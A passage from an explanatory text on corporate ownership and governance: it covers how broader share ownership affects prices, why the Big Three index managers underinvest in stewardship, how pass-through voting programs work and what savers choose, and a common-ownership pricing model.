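They illustrate this with two companies that sell the same product, which costs $40 per unit to make. Customers would take 100 units if the product were free, and they buy one fewer for each dollar of the price. When each company maximizes its own profit, the price settles at $60 and the companies together earn $800. Customers also gain $800, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid. With perfect competition, the price would be $40 and customers would gain $1,800.

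If customers owned half of each company and managers still considered only profit, they would receive $400 in profits, for a total gain of $1,200. Even if they owned the companies entirely, they would gain only $1,600, because the high price would still prevent some worthwhile sales.

The result improves if managers weight customers' gains by the share of the company that customers own. The price then falls as that share rises, reaching $40 when customers own half of each company. Eldar and Van Loo note that the 50 percent figure depends on their assumptions. In the same model, customers would have to own all of a monopoly to get the competitive price, but only a tenth of each company if ten companies competed.

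Eldar and Van Loo suggest that households between the middle and the top tenth could own 22 or perhaps 30 percent of public companies, instead of about 11 percent (not counting pension plans). If customers owned 30 percent in the two-company model, the price would fall from $60 to $50, halfway to the competitive level, but only if managers compromise between their shareholders. If a simple majority of shares decides, the owners of the other 70 percent can keep the price at $60.

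The government could help people acquire shares by buying them for low-income households, requiring companies it rescues to give shares to the public, or investing part of Social Security in stocks. But large purchases could inflate share prices, and investing Social Security money would expose it to market losses. Eldar and Van Loo also acknowledge that rich and poor shareholders might fight over company policy, and that people may notice changes in their portfolios more readily than being overcharged.

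New shareholders might also oppose laws that would help them. They may wrongly believe that they gain overall from monopoly profits, and so put less pressure on the government to enforce competition and labor laws. Lee's argument about retirement savings and technology companies suggests that share ownership already makes some regulation harder to pass. Eldar and Van Loo therefore present broader ownership as an addition to competition and labor laws, not a replacement.

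Small shareholders would receive more income even if managers ignored them completely, so the case for sharing profits more widely is stronger than the case for expecting new owners to change what companies do.

### Needs and wants backed by money

The examples above measure customers' interests by what they are willing to pay, which depends on how much money they have. A person who can pay only $15 for a $20 product goes without it, and the company's sales figures look the same whether that person needs it badly or has little interest in it. Adding up gains in dollars has a similar problem, because saving $100 matters more to a family behind on its rent than to a millionaire.

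A company's owners may even want to charge more for a product when people badly need it. In the owner-customer formula, the preferred markup rises as demand becomes less elastic, meaning that customers cut back less when the price goes up. An owner who buys none of the product prefers a price of twice its cost if the elasticity is 2, and five times its cost if the elasticity is 1.25.

People can't easily stop buying cancer drugs. Gans and colleagues describe how Aspen Pharmacare bought the rights to several of these drugs from GlaxoSmithKline in 2009. In Britain, the price of the leukemia drug Busulfan rose from £5.20 to £65.22 in 2013, and another leukemia drug, Chlorambucil, became almost five times as expensive. Aspen's share price rose almost sevenfold between the purchase and the period after the price increases. A patient with a small stake in Aspen through a pension fund would have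 gained very little from this rise.

Equal ownership would help poor people meet their needs by giving them more money to spend, but companies would still respond mainly to what customers buy, and people sometimes buy things that harm them. If smokers owned a cigarette company in exact proportion to how much they smoked, they would all want it to sell cigarettes at cost. The lower price would probably lead them to smoke more.

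## How asset managers use savers' votes

The owners in the examples above cast their own votes, but most savers don't get a ballot, because their fund is the legal shareholder. The fund's directors or trustees formally approve the votes. But the manager recommends how to vote and casts the ballots, as the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst (2022) explain in *Big Three Power, and Why It Matters*.

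Two funds that track the same index hold nearly the same shares, so savers mostly choose between them on cost. That favors large managers, who can spread their expenses over more money. Large exchange-traded funds, whose units people buy and sell like shares, are also cheaper to trade, and large managers can quickly copy a small rival's popular product. Bebchuk and Hirst use these advantages to explain why BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, known as the Big Three, dominate index investing. Savers who pick a cheap fund therefore unintentionally concentrate votes among a few managers.

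### The Big Three's share of the vote

*Say on Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) estimates that roughly 71 percent of retail shareholders, who are individuals investing for themselves, and 9 percent of institutions don't vote. The Big Three consistently vote, so they have a larger share of the votes than of the stock. If they own 22 of a company's 100 shares and only 80 shares are voted, they cast 27.5 percent of the votes.

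Their actual position is very similar. The table gives Bebchuk and Hirst's estimates for a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies.

| End of year | Big Three's share of stock | Big Three's share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 10.8% | 12.5% |
| 2014 | 16.5% | 21.4% |
| 2017 | 19.5% | 25.4% |
| 2021 | 21.9% | 27.5% |

These figures slightly overstate the managers' control, because some large clients direct the votes on their own shares. Bebchuk and Hirst had earlier projected, from the trend up to 2017, that the Big Three would cast about 34 percent of S&P 500 votes in 2028 and 41 percent in 2038. Growth has since slowed. The Big Three already had 27.7 percent of the votes in 2019, and Goswami (2025), in *Activist investors are losing the Big Three*, puts their holdings in late 2025 at roughly 20 percent of the whole American stock market. (The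 review of pay votes mentioned above says they hold only 15 to 16 percent of the S&P 500, which is hard to reconcile with the other estimates.)

The law professor John Coates, who counts Fidelity as a fourth large index manager, calls this kind of concentration a "problem of twelve". In *The Problem of Twelve*, Coates (2023) says the problem arises when a small number of institutions gain outsized influence over a nation's politics and economy. The number twelve refers to people, as Coates predicted in a 2018 paper that a dozen or fewer would soon control most public companies. Hu, Bishop and Partnoy (2026) say in *Mirror Voting* that about a dozen professionals at the Big Three already vote the shares of America's largest companies for millions of savers.

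Leatherberry objected that scattered funds would have to pool their votes. That objection is much weaker now that three managers cast more than a quarter of the votes. The three don't vote as a single bloc, but Bebchuk and Hirst report that their votes are significantly correlated.

The political economist Benjamin Braun calls the new arrangement asset manager capitalism. American shareholders were long thought to be scattered and weak, but in *Asset Manager Capitalism as a Corporate Governance Regime*, Braun argues that shareholdings have become concentrated again over the past century, in a few very large management firms with stakes across the whole market. In *Exit, Control, and Politics* (2022), Braun adds that investors' power now depends more on control than on the threat to sell, which Migué considered more effective than voting. These asset managers are universal owners, meaning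 their holdings are so broad that their returns depend on the whole economy. Climate damage to any industry could therefore hurt their funds, and Braun asks why they haven't steered companies away from fossil fuels.

Coates fears that asset managers will use their power too much, while Bebchuk and Hirst think the way managers earn their money will lead them to use it too little.

### What a manager earns from a better company

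Suppose an index fund owns 8 percent of a $100 billion company. The fund's manager practices stewardship, which means it votes the shares and talks privately with the company to influence how it is run. If this raises the company's value by 1 percent, or $1 billion, the fund's investors gain $80 million. If the manager charges them 0.05 percent of their assets each year, its annual income rises by $40,000.

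The manager collects that extra fee for as long as the money stays in the fund. Even if the money stayed forever, $40,000 a year would be worth only about $800,000 today, assuming a 5 percent annual discount rate and no further growth. That is 1 percent of what the investors gained. A manager interested only in fees would therefore turn down a $2 million project that would earn its investors $80 million.

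The remaining $920 million goes to the company's other shareholders, including savers in rival index funds, who paid nothing for the improvement. The manager can't advertise better returns than those rivals, because every fund that tracks the index gets the same benefit. Shareholder Forum's *Index Fund Stewardship* (2018), which presents Bebchuk and Hirst's analysis, says that competition among index funds gives managers no reason to seek such gains. A manager that raised its fee to pay for more research would lose customers to cheaper funds. Hu and colleagues note that some of the largest index funds charge only 0.03 or 0.04 percent, less than the fee in the example.

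In *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019), Bebchuk and Hirst conclude that index fund managers have strong incentives to spend too little on stewardship and to defer too much to company executives. A manager that opposes executives could lose business from their companies, such as a contract to run a retirement plan. It might also face stricter disclosure rules or a political backlash.

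The Big Three's spending on stewardship fits this argument. Using Bebchuk and Hirst's figures, Hu and colleagues report that for each $1 billion BlackRock had invested in a company, it spent less than $5,000 and four working days a year on stewardship. At that rate, the $8 billion stake in the example would get less than $40,000 and 32 days of one person's time a year. Vanguard and State Street spent about half as much per $1 billion, and the three managers together spent less than 0.2 percent of their fee income on stewardship. BlackRock's stewardship team, the largest in the industry, has about seventy professionals to cover thousands of companies.

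Lewellen and Lewellen (2022) estimate larger rewards in *Institutional Investors and Corporate Governance*. They estimate that in 2017 the average institution earned an extra $129,000 a year in fees when one of its holdings rose by 1 percent. The amount ranged from $19,600 for small companies to $307,600 for large ones. These estimates include both fees on the higher value of existing investments and fees on new money that good returns attract. But the average covers institutions in general, and an index fund has less to gain from new money because its rivals' returns rise too.

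*Index Funds and Corporate Governance* (Kahan and Rock, 2020) concludes that the Big Three have among the strongest incentives of any investors to cast informed votes. Their scale helps with questions that come up at every company. BlackRock managed about $4.9 trillion in index equity investments in 2022. If a better policy on board elections raised the value of all those companies by 0.1 percent, clients would gain $4.9 billion, and a 0.05 percent fee on that gain would bring BlackRock about $2.5 million a year. That could pay for a small team, but BlackRock would still have little reason to find out whether a particular battery company has the right chief executive.

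Defenders of the Big Three also argue that good stewardship attracts clients. A large pension fund can move its money if it dislikes how a manager votes, so a manager's reputation may be worth more than the fee example suggests. Bebchuk and Hirst doubt that competition for clients, or the size and breadth of the managers' holdings, gives managers enough incentive to do serious stewardship work at individual companies.

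### What index funds do with their votes

Vanguard votes at far more companies than it talks to. In 2025 it voted on 190,710 proposals at 13,432 companies and held talks with 1,336, or about one in ten, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). In the United States it talked with about one in six.

Most votes go the way management wants. *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that resolutions proposed by management received 95.6 percent support on average in 2025. The ten largest American asset managers, including the Big Three, supported management more than forty smaller firms did. Many of these resolutions are routine, such as approving an auditor, so high support doesn't necessarily show that asset managers are neglecting their job.

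The Big Three also differ in how often they oppose directors. In the sample used in *Divergent Mandates* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), State Street opposed 10.7 percent of the directors it voted on in 2025, while Vanguard opposed fewer than 5 percent. When investors nominated their own candidates to replace sitting directors, all three managers mostly backed the existing board. Goswami reports that Vanguard voted for 8.6 percent of these challengers in 2025, State Street for 11 percent and BlackRock for 14 percent. Some of the challengers may have deserved to lose, so these figures don't prove that the managers were too deferential to existing boards.

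It is also hard to tell from voting records whether index funds change how companies are run, because index funds and other investors may own different kinds of companies. Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2022) tried to isolate the funds' effect in *Do Index Funds Monitor?*. They used changes in fund holdings that didn't result from the companies' own governance, according to an earlier version of the paper. Such changes can happen when a stock moves from one index to another, which forces index funds to buy or sell it regardless of how well the company is run.

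Heath and colleagues found that index funds were less likely than active funds, which choose their investments, to oppose management on contentious governance issues. They found no evidence that index funds influenced companies effectively through public or private engagement. Index fund ownership also led to less independent boards and a weaker link between executives' pay and performance. Index funds sold 16 percent of their holdings each year, according to the earlier version of the paper, but they didn't use these sales to enforce good governance.

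In a survey of the research, the economist Alon Brav and co-authors call the effect of passive ownership on corporate governance "very much unsettled". They cite work by Appel, Gormley and Keim that found passive funds reduced company managers' power, and studies, including one by Heath and colleagues, that found the opposite.

The effect of index fund growth may depend on which investors the funds replace. In simulations in *The Economics of Investor Engagement* (Heath, Ringgenberg and Macciocchi, 2026), investors' engagement created less value overall when index funds grew and some active managers left the market, but not when all active managers shrank in proportion. An active manager that stays can still put pressure on companies, even with less money, and index fund savers benefit from that work without paying for it.

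Hu and colleagues recalculated the results of about 645,000 votes at American companies between 2005 and 2025 as if index funds had used mirror voting, which means splitting their votes in the same proportions as other shareholders. Although index funds had a lot of votes, only 12 results would have changed, and none of them was a director election.

The same study gives some evidence against the view that index funds always obey management. Thousands of results would have been different if the funds had always followed management's recommendations. The same is true if they had always followed proxy advisers, firms that recommend how investors should vote. But the calculation leaves out influence before a vote, such as when a board drops a plan because it expects large investors to oppose it. Bebchuk and Hirst argue that even votes management wins can influence executives, who want to avoid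 visible opposition from a large group of shareholders.

### Less support for social and environmental proposals

Some votes are on shareholder proposals, such as a request that a company report its carbon emissions. Average support for environmental and social proposals fell from 18.8 percent in 2023 to 11.6 percent in 2025, according to *US Proxy-Voting Trends*.

The Big Three's support was even lower. InvestmentNews' *Big three US money managers cut ESG support* (2024) reports that State Street backed 6 percent of environmental proposals and 7 percent of social ones in the first half of 2024. BlackRock backed 4 percent of environmental and social proposals in the year to June, and Vanguard backed none. In 2025, Vanguard considered 241 such proposals at American companies and again supported none. It is very unlikely that all of Vanguard's savers opposed all 241, but when a manager votes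 a fund's shares as a block, the vote does not reflect any disagreement among its savers.

The managers have also changed what they ask of companies. *The Big Three & ESG*, a guide to their policies by the law firm Weil, notes that for 2026 all three removed references to board diversity and scaled back their expectations about sustainability disclosures.

Shareholders now have fewer governance and sustainability proposals to vote on. The research firm Morningstar counted 331 that went to a vote in the year to June 2026, 34 percent fewer than the year before and about half the 2024 number, according to *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026). Average support for shareholder proposals of all kinds rose to 27.9 percent in 2026, according to *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026). Investors may have become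 more sympathetic, but the average can also rise if unpopular proposals no longer reach the ballot.

### New rules and divided voting teams

American regulators have made it riskier for large managers to press companies for change. An investor that owns more than 5 percent of a company must disclose its stake. If it doesn't intend to influence control of the company, it can use a short form, Schedule 13G. Otherwise it must file the much more demanding Schedule 13D. The Big Three own more than 5 percent of many companies, so losing the short form would be a serious burden.

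In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, took a stricter view of who could use the short form, which affected managers that pressed companies on environmental and social issues. BlackRock and Vanguard temporarily cut back their meetings with companies, according to *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (Almazora, 2026). In September 2026 the SEC clarified that routine engagement wouldn't cause a problem.

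A month later the SEC warned about coordinated campaigns. The warning stemmed from a 2021 case in which the hedge fund Engine No. 1 replaced three directors at ExxonMobil with the backing of Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors concerned about climate risk. BlackRock and State Street belonged to the coalition for a time, but Vanguard never joined. The SEC decided not to charge the three managers over their part in the revolt, but it said that belonging to a group that aims to replace a company's directors could count against an investor's right to use the short form.

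The SEC's report also described some pension funds in the coalition pushing the asset managers to take tougher positions. Pension funds represent savers, so this pressure was one way for savers' concerns to reach a company's board, though the funds may not have known what most of their members wanted. The warning gives managers a reason to be more careful about joining such campaigns.

Proxy advisers, mainly Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have also come under pressure. When a fund manager follows their recommendations automatically, both the manager and the adviser stand between the saver and the company. Bebchuk and Hirst point out that ISS sways a smaller share of votes than the Big Three hold, so advisers probably matter most to managers without large stewardship teams. In December 2025 an executive order directed regulators to scrutinize proxy advisers. A year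 later, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that fund managers remain responsible for their votes even when they use such advice (EconoTimes, *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes*, 2026).

Each of the Big Three is also splitting its stewardship team in two, with separate decision-makers and voting policies, according to *The Big Three Shift Approach to Stewardship*. BlackRock has one team for its active funds and another for the rest. At Vanguard, one team handles global index funds and most foreign shares, while the other handles certain specialized American index funds and quantitative funds.

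The split could eventually make the concentration of votes less of a concern, since six teams would make the decisions that three used to make. So far it has changed little at Vanguard. Westcott reports in *Vanguard Releases 2026 U.S. Voting Policies* that Vanguard's two teams are following identical policies for American companies in 2026, though they may diverge later. Both teams also still work for the same parent company and earn their money from fees, so the split gives neither a stronger incentive to study individual companies.

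In early December 2026, the SEC told investment managers that they don't have to vote. Hu and colleagues had noted that the law essentially required index funds to vote the shares they hold. Under the new guidance, a manager and its client can agree that the manager will vote only on certain matters, formally abstain or not vote. The manager can also use mirror voting or pass-through voting.

A manager that does vote must have a reasonable understanding of its client's objectives and vote in the client's best interest, according to the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*. When the client is an index fund, the main objective is usually to match the index. The fund's investors may also care about their jobs or the air they breathe, but a fund's objectives don't normally include these concerns.

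If index funds stayed out of votes entirely, some companies might not have enough shares represented to hold a valid meeting. Hu and colleagues estimate that one in ten meetings would have fallen short. The SEC cites a later estimate of about 3 percent and notes that formal abstentions count toward the required minimum.

Mirror voting, in which index funds split their votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders, avoids that difficulty. The INDEX Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest index fund managers to use it. But mirror voting would give other shareholders more power. Suppose index funds cast 27.5 percent of the votes at a company and a hedge fund casts 10 percent. The hedge fund then casts 13.8 percent of the votes that don't come from index funds. If the index funds copied that split, the hedge fund would effectively decide 13.8 percent of the total vote, partly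 with shares that savers had paid for.

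## What say savers have over their funds

A saver who dislikes how an index fund votes can leave the fund or complain to its manager. Some pension funds let members elect trustees, and some survey members for their views. Since 2022, the largest asset managers have let a growing number of investors choose how a fund votes their portion of its shares.

### Leaving and complaining

If a saver withdraws $50,000 in protest from an index fund that charges 0.05 percent a year, the manager loses at most $25 a year in fees. If the fund is exchange-traded, the manager may lose nothing, because another investor usually buys the saver's units.

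Leaving a fund can be expensive for a saver who owes tax on the gain. If the investment has grown by $20,000 in an ordinary taxable account, a 15 percent tax on the gain would be $3,000. The saver also needs a better fund to move to, and a rival that tracks the same index may vote in much the same way. Workers with a 401(k) can usually switch only among the funds their employer offers, and members of a defined-benefit plan generally can't move their pension while they keep the job.

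A pension fund can threaten to withdraw more money than a single saver can. In 2025 PFZW, which invests for Dutch health and welfare workers, withdrew about €14 billion from BlackRock amid concern about BlackRock's record on climate votes. But the fund's board made that decision, and members who disagreed could not keep their share of the money at BlackRock.

Complaints also work better when many people make them together. In 2021, after years of campaigning by members, ABP, the Dutch pension fund for government and education workers, said it would sell more than €15 billion of investments in fossil fuel producers. It said large groups of members and employers wanted this. The sale satisfied the campaigners, but ABP lost the votes attached to the shares.

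### Electing trustees

Most 401(k) savers don't elect the people who run their plan, because the employer appoints them. In American plans that a union negotiates with several employers, workers' representatives must hold half the trustee seats, but the union often picks those representatives. Members of California's main public pension fund, CalPERS, elect six of its thirteen board members. British law generally requires at least a third of a workplace pension's trustees to be nominated by members.

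Electing trustees may also lower a fund's returns. In *Political Representation and Governance*, Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh (2018) studied American public pension funds' investments in private equity, mostly companies not listed on a stock exchange. Funds did worse when elected rank-and-file members dominated the board, apparently because these trustees had less financial experience. State officials on the board were associated with even worse results, although they had more training in finance. The study didn't test whether elected trustees make companies more responsive to members' needs.

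Even a trustee who wins an election by promising to protect jobs has to follow the same law as the other trustees.

### What the law lets a pension fund consider

The main American law on private employers' pension plans is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA). It requires the people in charge of a plan to act solely in the interest of its members, and only to provide benefits and pay reasonable expenses. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the Supreme Court held that "benefits" here means financial benefits, such as retirement income.

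A plan may therefore press a company to cut pollution if it expects this to raise returns, but it can't accept lower returns so that members breathe cleaner air. Similarly, a plan for insurance claims processors couldn't oppose profitable automation just because its members would lose their jobs.

The Labor Department has repeatedly changed its guidance on applying this duty. A 2020 rule required plans to choose investments on financial factors alone, with a narrow exception for ties. Under a 2022 rule, climate change and other environmental or social factors could count as relevant to risk and return. If two investments served a plan's financial interests equally well, the plan could choose the one with other benefits. Employers could also consider workers' preferences when choosing a 401(k) menu, as long as every option was prudent. A federal court in Texas upheld the 2022 rule for a second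 time in February 2025, but in May the department said it would stop defending the rule and replace it.

Another Texas case dealt directly with how asset managers vote. In January 2025 a federal judge ruled that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty to employees by allowing BlackRock, which managed money for its 401(k) plan, to pursue environmental and social aims. The evidence included BlackRock's support for the new ExxonMobil directors in 2021. In September the judge awarded no damages, because the employees hadn't proved a financial loss, but ordered the airline to keep nonfinancial aims out of the plan's votes. The case gives employers a reason to hesitate before acting on their workers' views about climate change, even when most workers share those views.

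ERISA doesn't cover state and local government plans, which fall under state law instead. Some states forbid these plans from pursuing nonfinancial aims, while others order them to sell particular kinds of investments.

Dutch funds must also invest prudently and in their members' interest, but they have more freedom in how they do so. European Union law requires member states to let pension funds consider the long-term effects of their investments on environmental, social and governance factors. Dutch law requires funds to disclose how they take account of the environment, human rights and social relations. Workers and pensioners commonly have representatives on fund boards, alongside those of employers. This representation partly makes up for members having little choice of fund, since many Dutch workers must belong to the one for their industry.

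### What savers want and will pay for

Bauer, Ruof and Smeets (2021) report in *Get Real!* that a Dutch fund for retail workers gave its members a vote on its investment policy and promised to act on the result. The vote was on whether the fund should do more to press companies on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which include climate action and decent work. About two thirds of those who took part said yes. Many supported the policy even though they expected it to reduce returns, and support remained strong after the fund put it into practice.

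The choice had real consequences, so it is better evidence than an ordinary opinion poll. But people who answer a pension survey may care more about such issues than people who ignore it, and a yes-or-no vote doesn't measure how much members would give up from their pensions.

American savers seem more divided. In *Four Facts About ESG Beliefs and Investor Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues surveyed Vanguard clients about ESG investing, which takes environmental, social and governance issues into account. Forty-five percent saw no reason to invest this way, 25 percent were motivated mainly by ethics, 22 percent by protection against climate risk and 7 percent by higher returns. On average, respondents expected ESG investments to earn 1.4 percentage points a year less than the market over ten years. Even among people with ethical motives, only those who expected ESG funds to beat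 the market held meaningful amounts of them.

Both results can be right. The Dutch members decided on a policy for everyone, so each knew that others would share the cost, while a Vanguard client who buys an ESG fund bears the cost alone and has almost no effect on companies. The Dutch workers were also voting on engagement with companies, which may cost less than avoiding some shares.

People may also pay for a good cause with little regard for how much good it does. Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2023) found in *Do Investors Care about Impact?* that investors would pay extra for a sustainable investment, but not significantly more when it prevented much more carbon emissions. A fund could satisfy such savers with a policy that has little effect.

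### How many individuals vote

People who own shares directly can already vote them, but most don't. *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (Brav, Cain and Zytnick, 2019) found that individuals in its American records cast votes for only about 32 percent of their shares. People with larger holdings voted more often, so the proportion of owners who voted was lower than the proportion of shares voted. Turnout also fell when voting took more effort.

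Existing pass-through programs ask most investors to choose a general voting policy once. Deciding every vote would be a much bigger task, since one index fund can hold thousands of companies.

### Choosing a voting policy

The law professor Dorothy Lund proposed in 2018 that funds pass votes on nonroutine matters through to their investors. Lund (2025) recalls that Vanguard's chief executive at the time called the idea "irresponsible and ill-informed", but Vanguard started a voluntary program five years later. By mid-2026, more than 900 funds across the industry offered pass-through voting, up from roughly 400 a year earlier, according to data that Almazora reports.

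At Vanguard, an eligible saver logs in to a brokerage account or an outside voting website and picks one of the five policies described in Vanguard's *Investor Choice*. If savers with 3 percent of a fund's assets choose a policy, the fund votes about 3 percent of its shares that way. The choice stays in force until the saver changes it. If a saver does nothing, the fund votes that saver's portion under its own policy.

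BlackRock offers institutions much more control over votes than individuals. It lists sixteen voting policies from the advisers Egan-Jones, Glass Lewis and ISS, including Catholic, climate-focused and union-oriented ones. Some institutions can apply a policy of their own, and clients with separate accounts can decide particular votes. BlackRock first opened its voting program to individuals in 2024, in an S&P 500 fund with more than three million shareholder accounts. Investors in that fund can leave the votes to BlackRock or choose a ready-made policy, but they can't decide particular votes.

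State Street's program covers all its American institutional index equity funds and many of its exchange-traded and mutual funds. In June 2025, it offered up to eleven outside voting policies (State Street Global Advisors, 2025).

| Manager and date | Eligible assets | Assets using the program |
|---|---|---|
| BlackRock, June 2026 | $3.96 trillion | $923 billion (23%) |
| Vanguard, July 2026 | about $4 trillion | $151 billion (4%) |
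| State Street, June 2025 | about $1.9 trillion | adoption by US fund investors up 63% |

BlackRock's higher figure comes mostly from institutions. When a pension fund takes back its votes from BlackRock, its trustees gain influence, but its members gain influence only to the extent that they can sway the trustees. State Street's figure is a growth rate, so it doesn't show what proportion of investors take part.

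Vanguard (2026) reports that the number of investors participating in its program rose from 82,000 to 507,000 in a year, while the number eligible grew from about 4 million to nearly 22 million. Only about 2 percent of eligible investors took part in either year. Their share of eligible assets rose slightly, from 3.4 to 3.8 percent. Vanguard added four more funds in November 2026 and plans to include all its American stock index funds in 2027. Investors have already chosen policies for $120 billion in funds that will join.

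Many more investors say they want a voice than use one. In a mid-2026 survey for Vanguard, 85 percent of investors said managers should consider their preferences, and 55 percent expressed strong interest in voting programs. Convenience explains part of the gap. Figures in Vanguard (2025) imply that investors holding about 9 percent of eligible assets in Vanguard's own brokerage accounts took part that year, compared with roughly 1.5 percent for assets held elsewhere.

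In workplace plans, the employer usually chooses the voting policy. Nearly 80 employers with more than a million workers in their plans participate in Vanguard's program. Those workers' savings may now follow a different voting policy that the workers didn't choose. ERISA requires the employer to choose with the workers' financial benefit in mind.

### What they choose

The next table shows how participating Vanguard investors divided their assets among the policies. Some columns don't add up to 100 percent because of rounding.

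| Voting policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the company's board | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | not offered | not offered | 23% | 22% |
| Glass Lewis ESG | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| The fund's own policy | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| Mirror other shareholders | not offered | not offered | 1% | 1% |
| Don't vote | 2% | 2% | not offered | not offered |

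The most popular choice in 2026 gives the saver's votes to the company's board, which shareholder votes are supposed to hold accountable. The Wealth-Focused policy opposes environmental and social proposals unless they contribute directly to the company's revenue. The two policies together cover 60 percent of participating assets. Pass-through voting is therefore unlikely to make Vanguard's funds much more supportive of such proposals, which the funds' own policy already opposes.

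Support for the ESG policy may have fallen because the mix of funds in the program changed, rather than because savers changed their minds. One of the three funds in the 2023 program was an ESG fund, and in 2025 its participating investors still put 80 percent of their assets under the ESG policy. As the program expanded to ordinary funds, these investors became a smaller part of the total.

Wealthy investors also count for more in these figures. In Vanguard's brokerage accounts in 2025, participating clients with less than $100,000 to invest put 40 percent of their assets under the ESG policy and 8 percent under the Wealth-Focused one. Clients with at least $5 million put 13 percent under the ESG policy and 30 percent under the Wealth-Focused one. In 2026, 38 percent of investors under 30 chose the ESG policy, compared with 16 percent of those aged 62 to 80. Segal (2026), in *Vanguard Finds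 Younger Investors Choose ESG Voting Policy at Twice the Rate*, also reports that women choose it more often than men.

So even if everyone took part, pass-through voting would mostly express the views of people with large portfolios, who tend to be older.

### Whether more choice would help

Savers' choices currently have very little effect on companies. If Vanguard's eligible funds own 5 percent of the battery company, about 0.14 percent of its votes are controlled by investors who have chosen a policy other than the fund's own. Those votes are divided among several policies that often conflict.

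Brav, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution*, estimated that sixteen close votes in 2024 and 2025 would have gone the other way if Vanguard's program had applied to all of its indexed assets. In 2024, two proposals that challenged management and had Vanguard's support would have failed, because many participants preferred policies favorable to management. In 2025, the program would have helped challengers whom Vanguard opposed. In both years it would have worked against Vanguard's position, mainly by breaking up its large block of votes. The estimate depends on whether investors who have never chosen a policy would choose like those who have.

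A vote that better reflects savers' preferences can also be less informed. Malenko and Malenko (2023) study this conflict in *Voting Choice* with a model in which investors either vote themselves or leave the vote to a fund manager who knows more about the proposal.

Suppose a proposal is equally likely to raise or lower the value of each investor's stake by $100. The manager judges correctly 80 percent of the time, while the investors cannot predict which will happen. One investor would also pay $70 for the proposal's environmental effects. If this investor has the deciding vote, voting yes is worth $70, because the expected financial effect is zero. Leaving the decision to the manager is worth $65. The investor gains an expected $30 from the manager's judgment, plus $35 from the 50 percent chance that the manager approves the proposal and the environmental benefit follows.

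The investor gains $5 by voting, but each other investor loses an expected $30. In general, if the manager is right with probability p, investors keep their votes when the proposal's nonfinancial side matters more to them than (2p − 1) × $100, or $60 in this case. They ignore what others lose when the manager's knowledge goes unused.

In the model, letting investors choose between voting and delegating works well if they differ only in what they know. Well-informed investors vote and the others delegate, as long as information is free. If investors disagree about goals, choice can still work well when most people have moderate views and keep delegating, but it works badly when nearly everyone has strong views and votes without information. The manager may also do less research as fewer votes are delegated, which gives more investors a reason to stop delegating.

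Malenko and Malenko also show that some investors can delegate too much. If a vote is close despite the manager's large block of votes, most investors who vote for themselves must oppose the manager, and another investor who delegates helps the manager defeat them. The model therefore doesn't show that asset managers should keep all the votes, but in it, letting investors choose whether to delegate generally works better than forcing them all to vote. A manager may also offer this choice mainly to stop unhappy clients from leaving, even when investors as a group would be better off without it.

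How much this matters depends on how much managers know. If a manager's judgment is no better than a coin toss, p is one half and nothing is lost when investors vote for themselves. Index fund managers spend little on studying individual companies, so the loss may be small for many votes. It could be larger for a complicated merger, where even a modest research team knows more than most savers.

Savers who can choose a voting policy may still vote uninformed, because they need to know what each policy will do in practice. A saver might choose "Wealth-Focused" to earn a good return without realizing that the fund's own policy also aims to maximize long-term returns. Each broad policy also covers unrelated issues, so someone who cares only about animal welfare has to accept its positions on executive pay and board elections. No policy on Vanguard's menu is designed for a worker who wants companies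 to protect jobs or a customer who wants lower prices.

Brav and colleagues warn that a badly designed program could move power from asset managers to proxy advisers, who write many of the voting policies and may have little incentive to get them right. They recommend leaving managers enough votes to make stewardship worthwhile and matching policies more closely to what investors want.

Eldar and Van Loo suggest using information technology to ask savers about their preferences and then vote on their behalf. The technology could also pass the answers to fund managers, who would have a legal duty to consider them. Savers would not have to study thousands of ballots, and the system could cover concerns that current menus leave out, such as wages and prices. But someone would still have to decide which questions to ask and how to turn a general wish for good jobs into a vote on a particular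 merger.

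## How owning many companies changes what shareholders want

A saver with an index fund owns a small piece of nearly every listed airline. When one airline cuts fares to win passengers from another, the saver gains on one holding and loses on the other, and probably loses overall because passengers now pay less. The same fund may hold a coal company and an insurer that pays for storm damage. Someone who owns only the coal company has no financial reason to worry about the insurer's losses, but the fund's investors bear part of them.

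In both cases the saver earns most if each company maximizes the value of the whole portfolio rather than its own value. This incentive can raise prices, but it can also reduce pollution. Economists have mostly studied its effect on prices. They use the term "common ownership" when the same investors hold large stakes in competing companies. People who hope that investors with broad holdings will reduce pollution usually call them "universal owners".

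### Two rivals with the same owners

Suppose two companies sell the same product. Each unit costs $20 to make, and the price is $100 minus the total number of units sold. Each company's managers choose how many units to make to maximize the company's profit plus a weight, w, times its rival's profit. If w is 0, they ignore the rival's profit. If w is 1, they value both companies' profits equally, like a monopolist with two factories.

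If company A makes a units and company B makes b, each unit earns 80 − a − b dollars after costs. A's managers therefore maximize

(80 − a − b)(a + wb)

One more unit from A brings in 80 − a − b dollars, but it lowers the price of everything both companies sell by a dollar. A's managers count the whole loss on their own units and a fraction w of the loss on B's. They stop expanding when

80 − a − b = a + wb

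B's managers face the same choice, so each company makes 80/(3 + w) units, and the price is

P = 100 − 160/(3 + w)

| Weight on rival's profit | Price | Units sold | Combined profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $46.67 | 53.3 | $1,422 | $1,422 |
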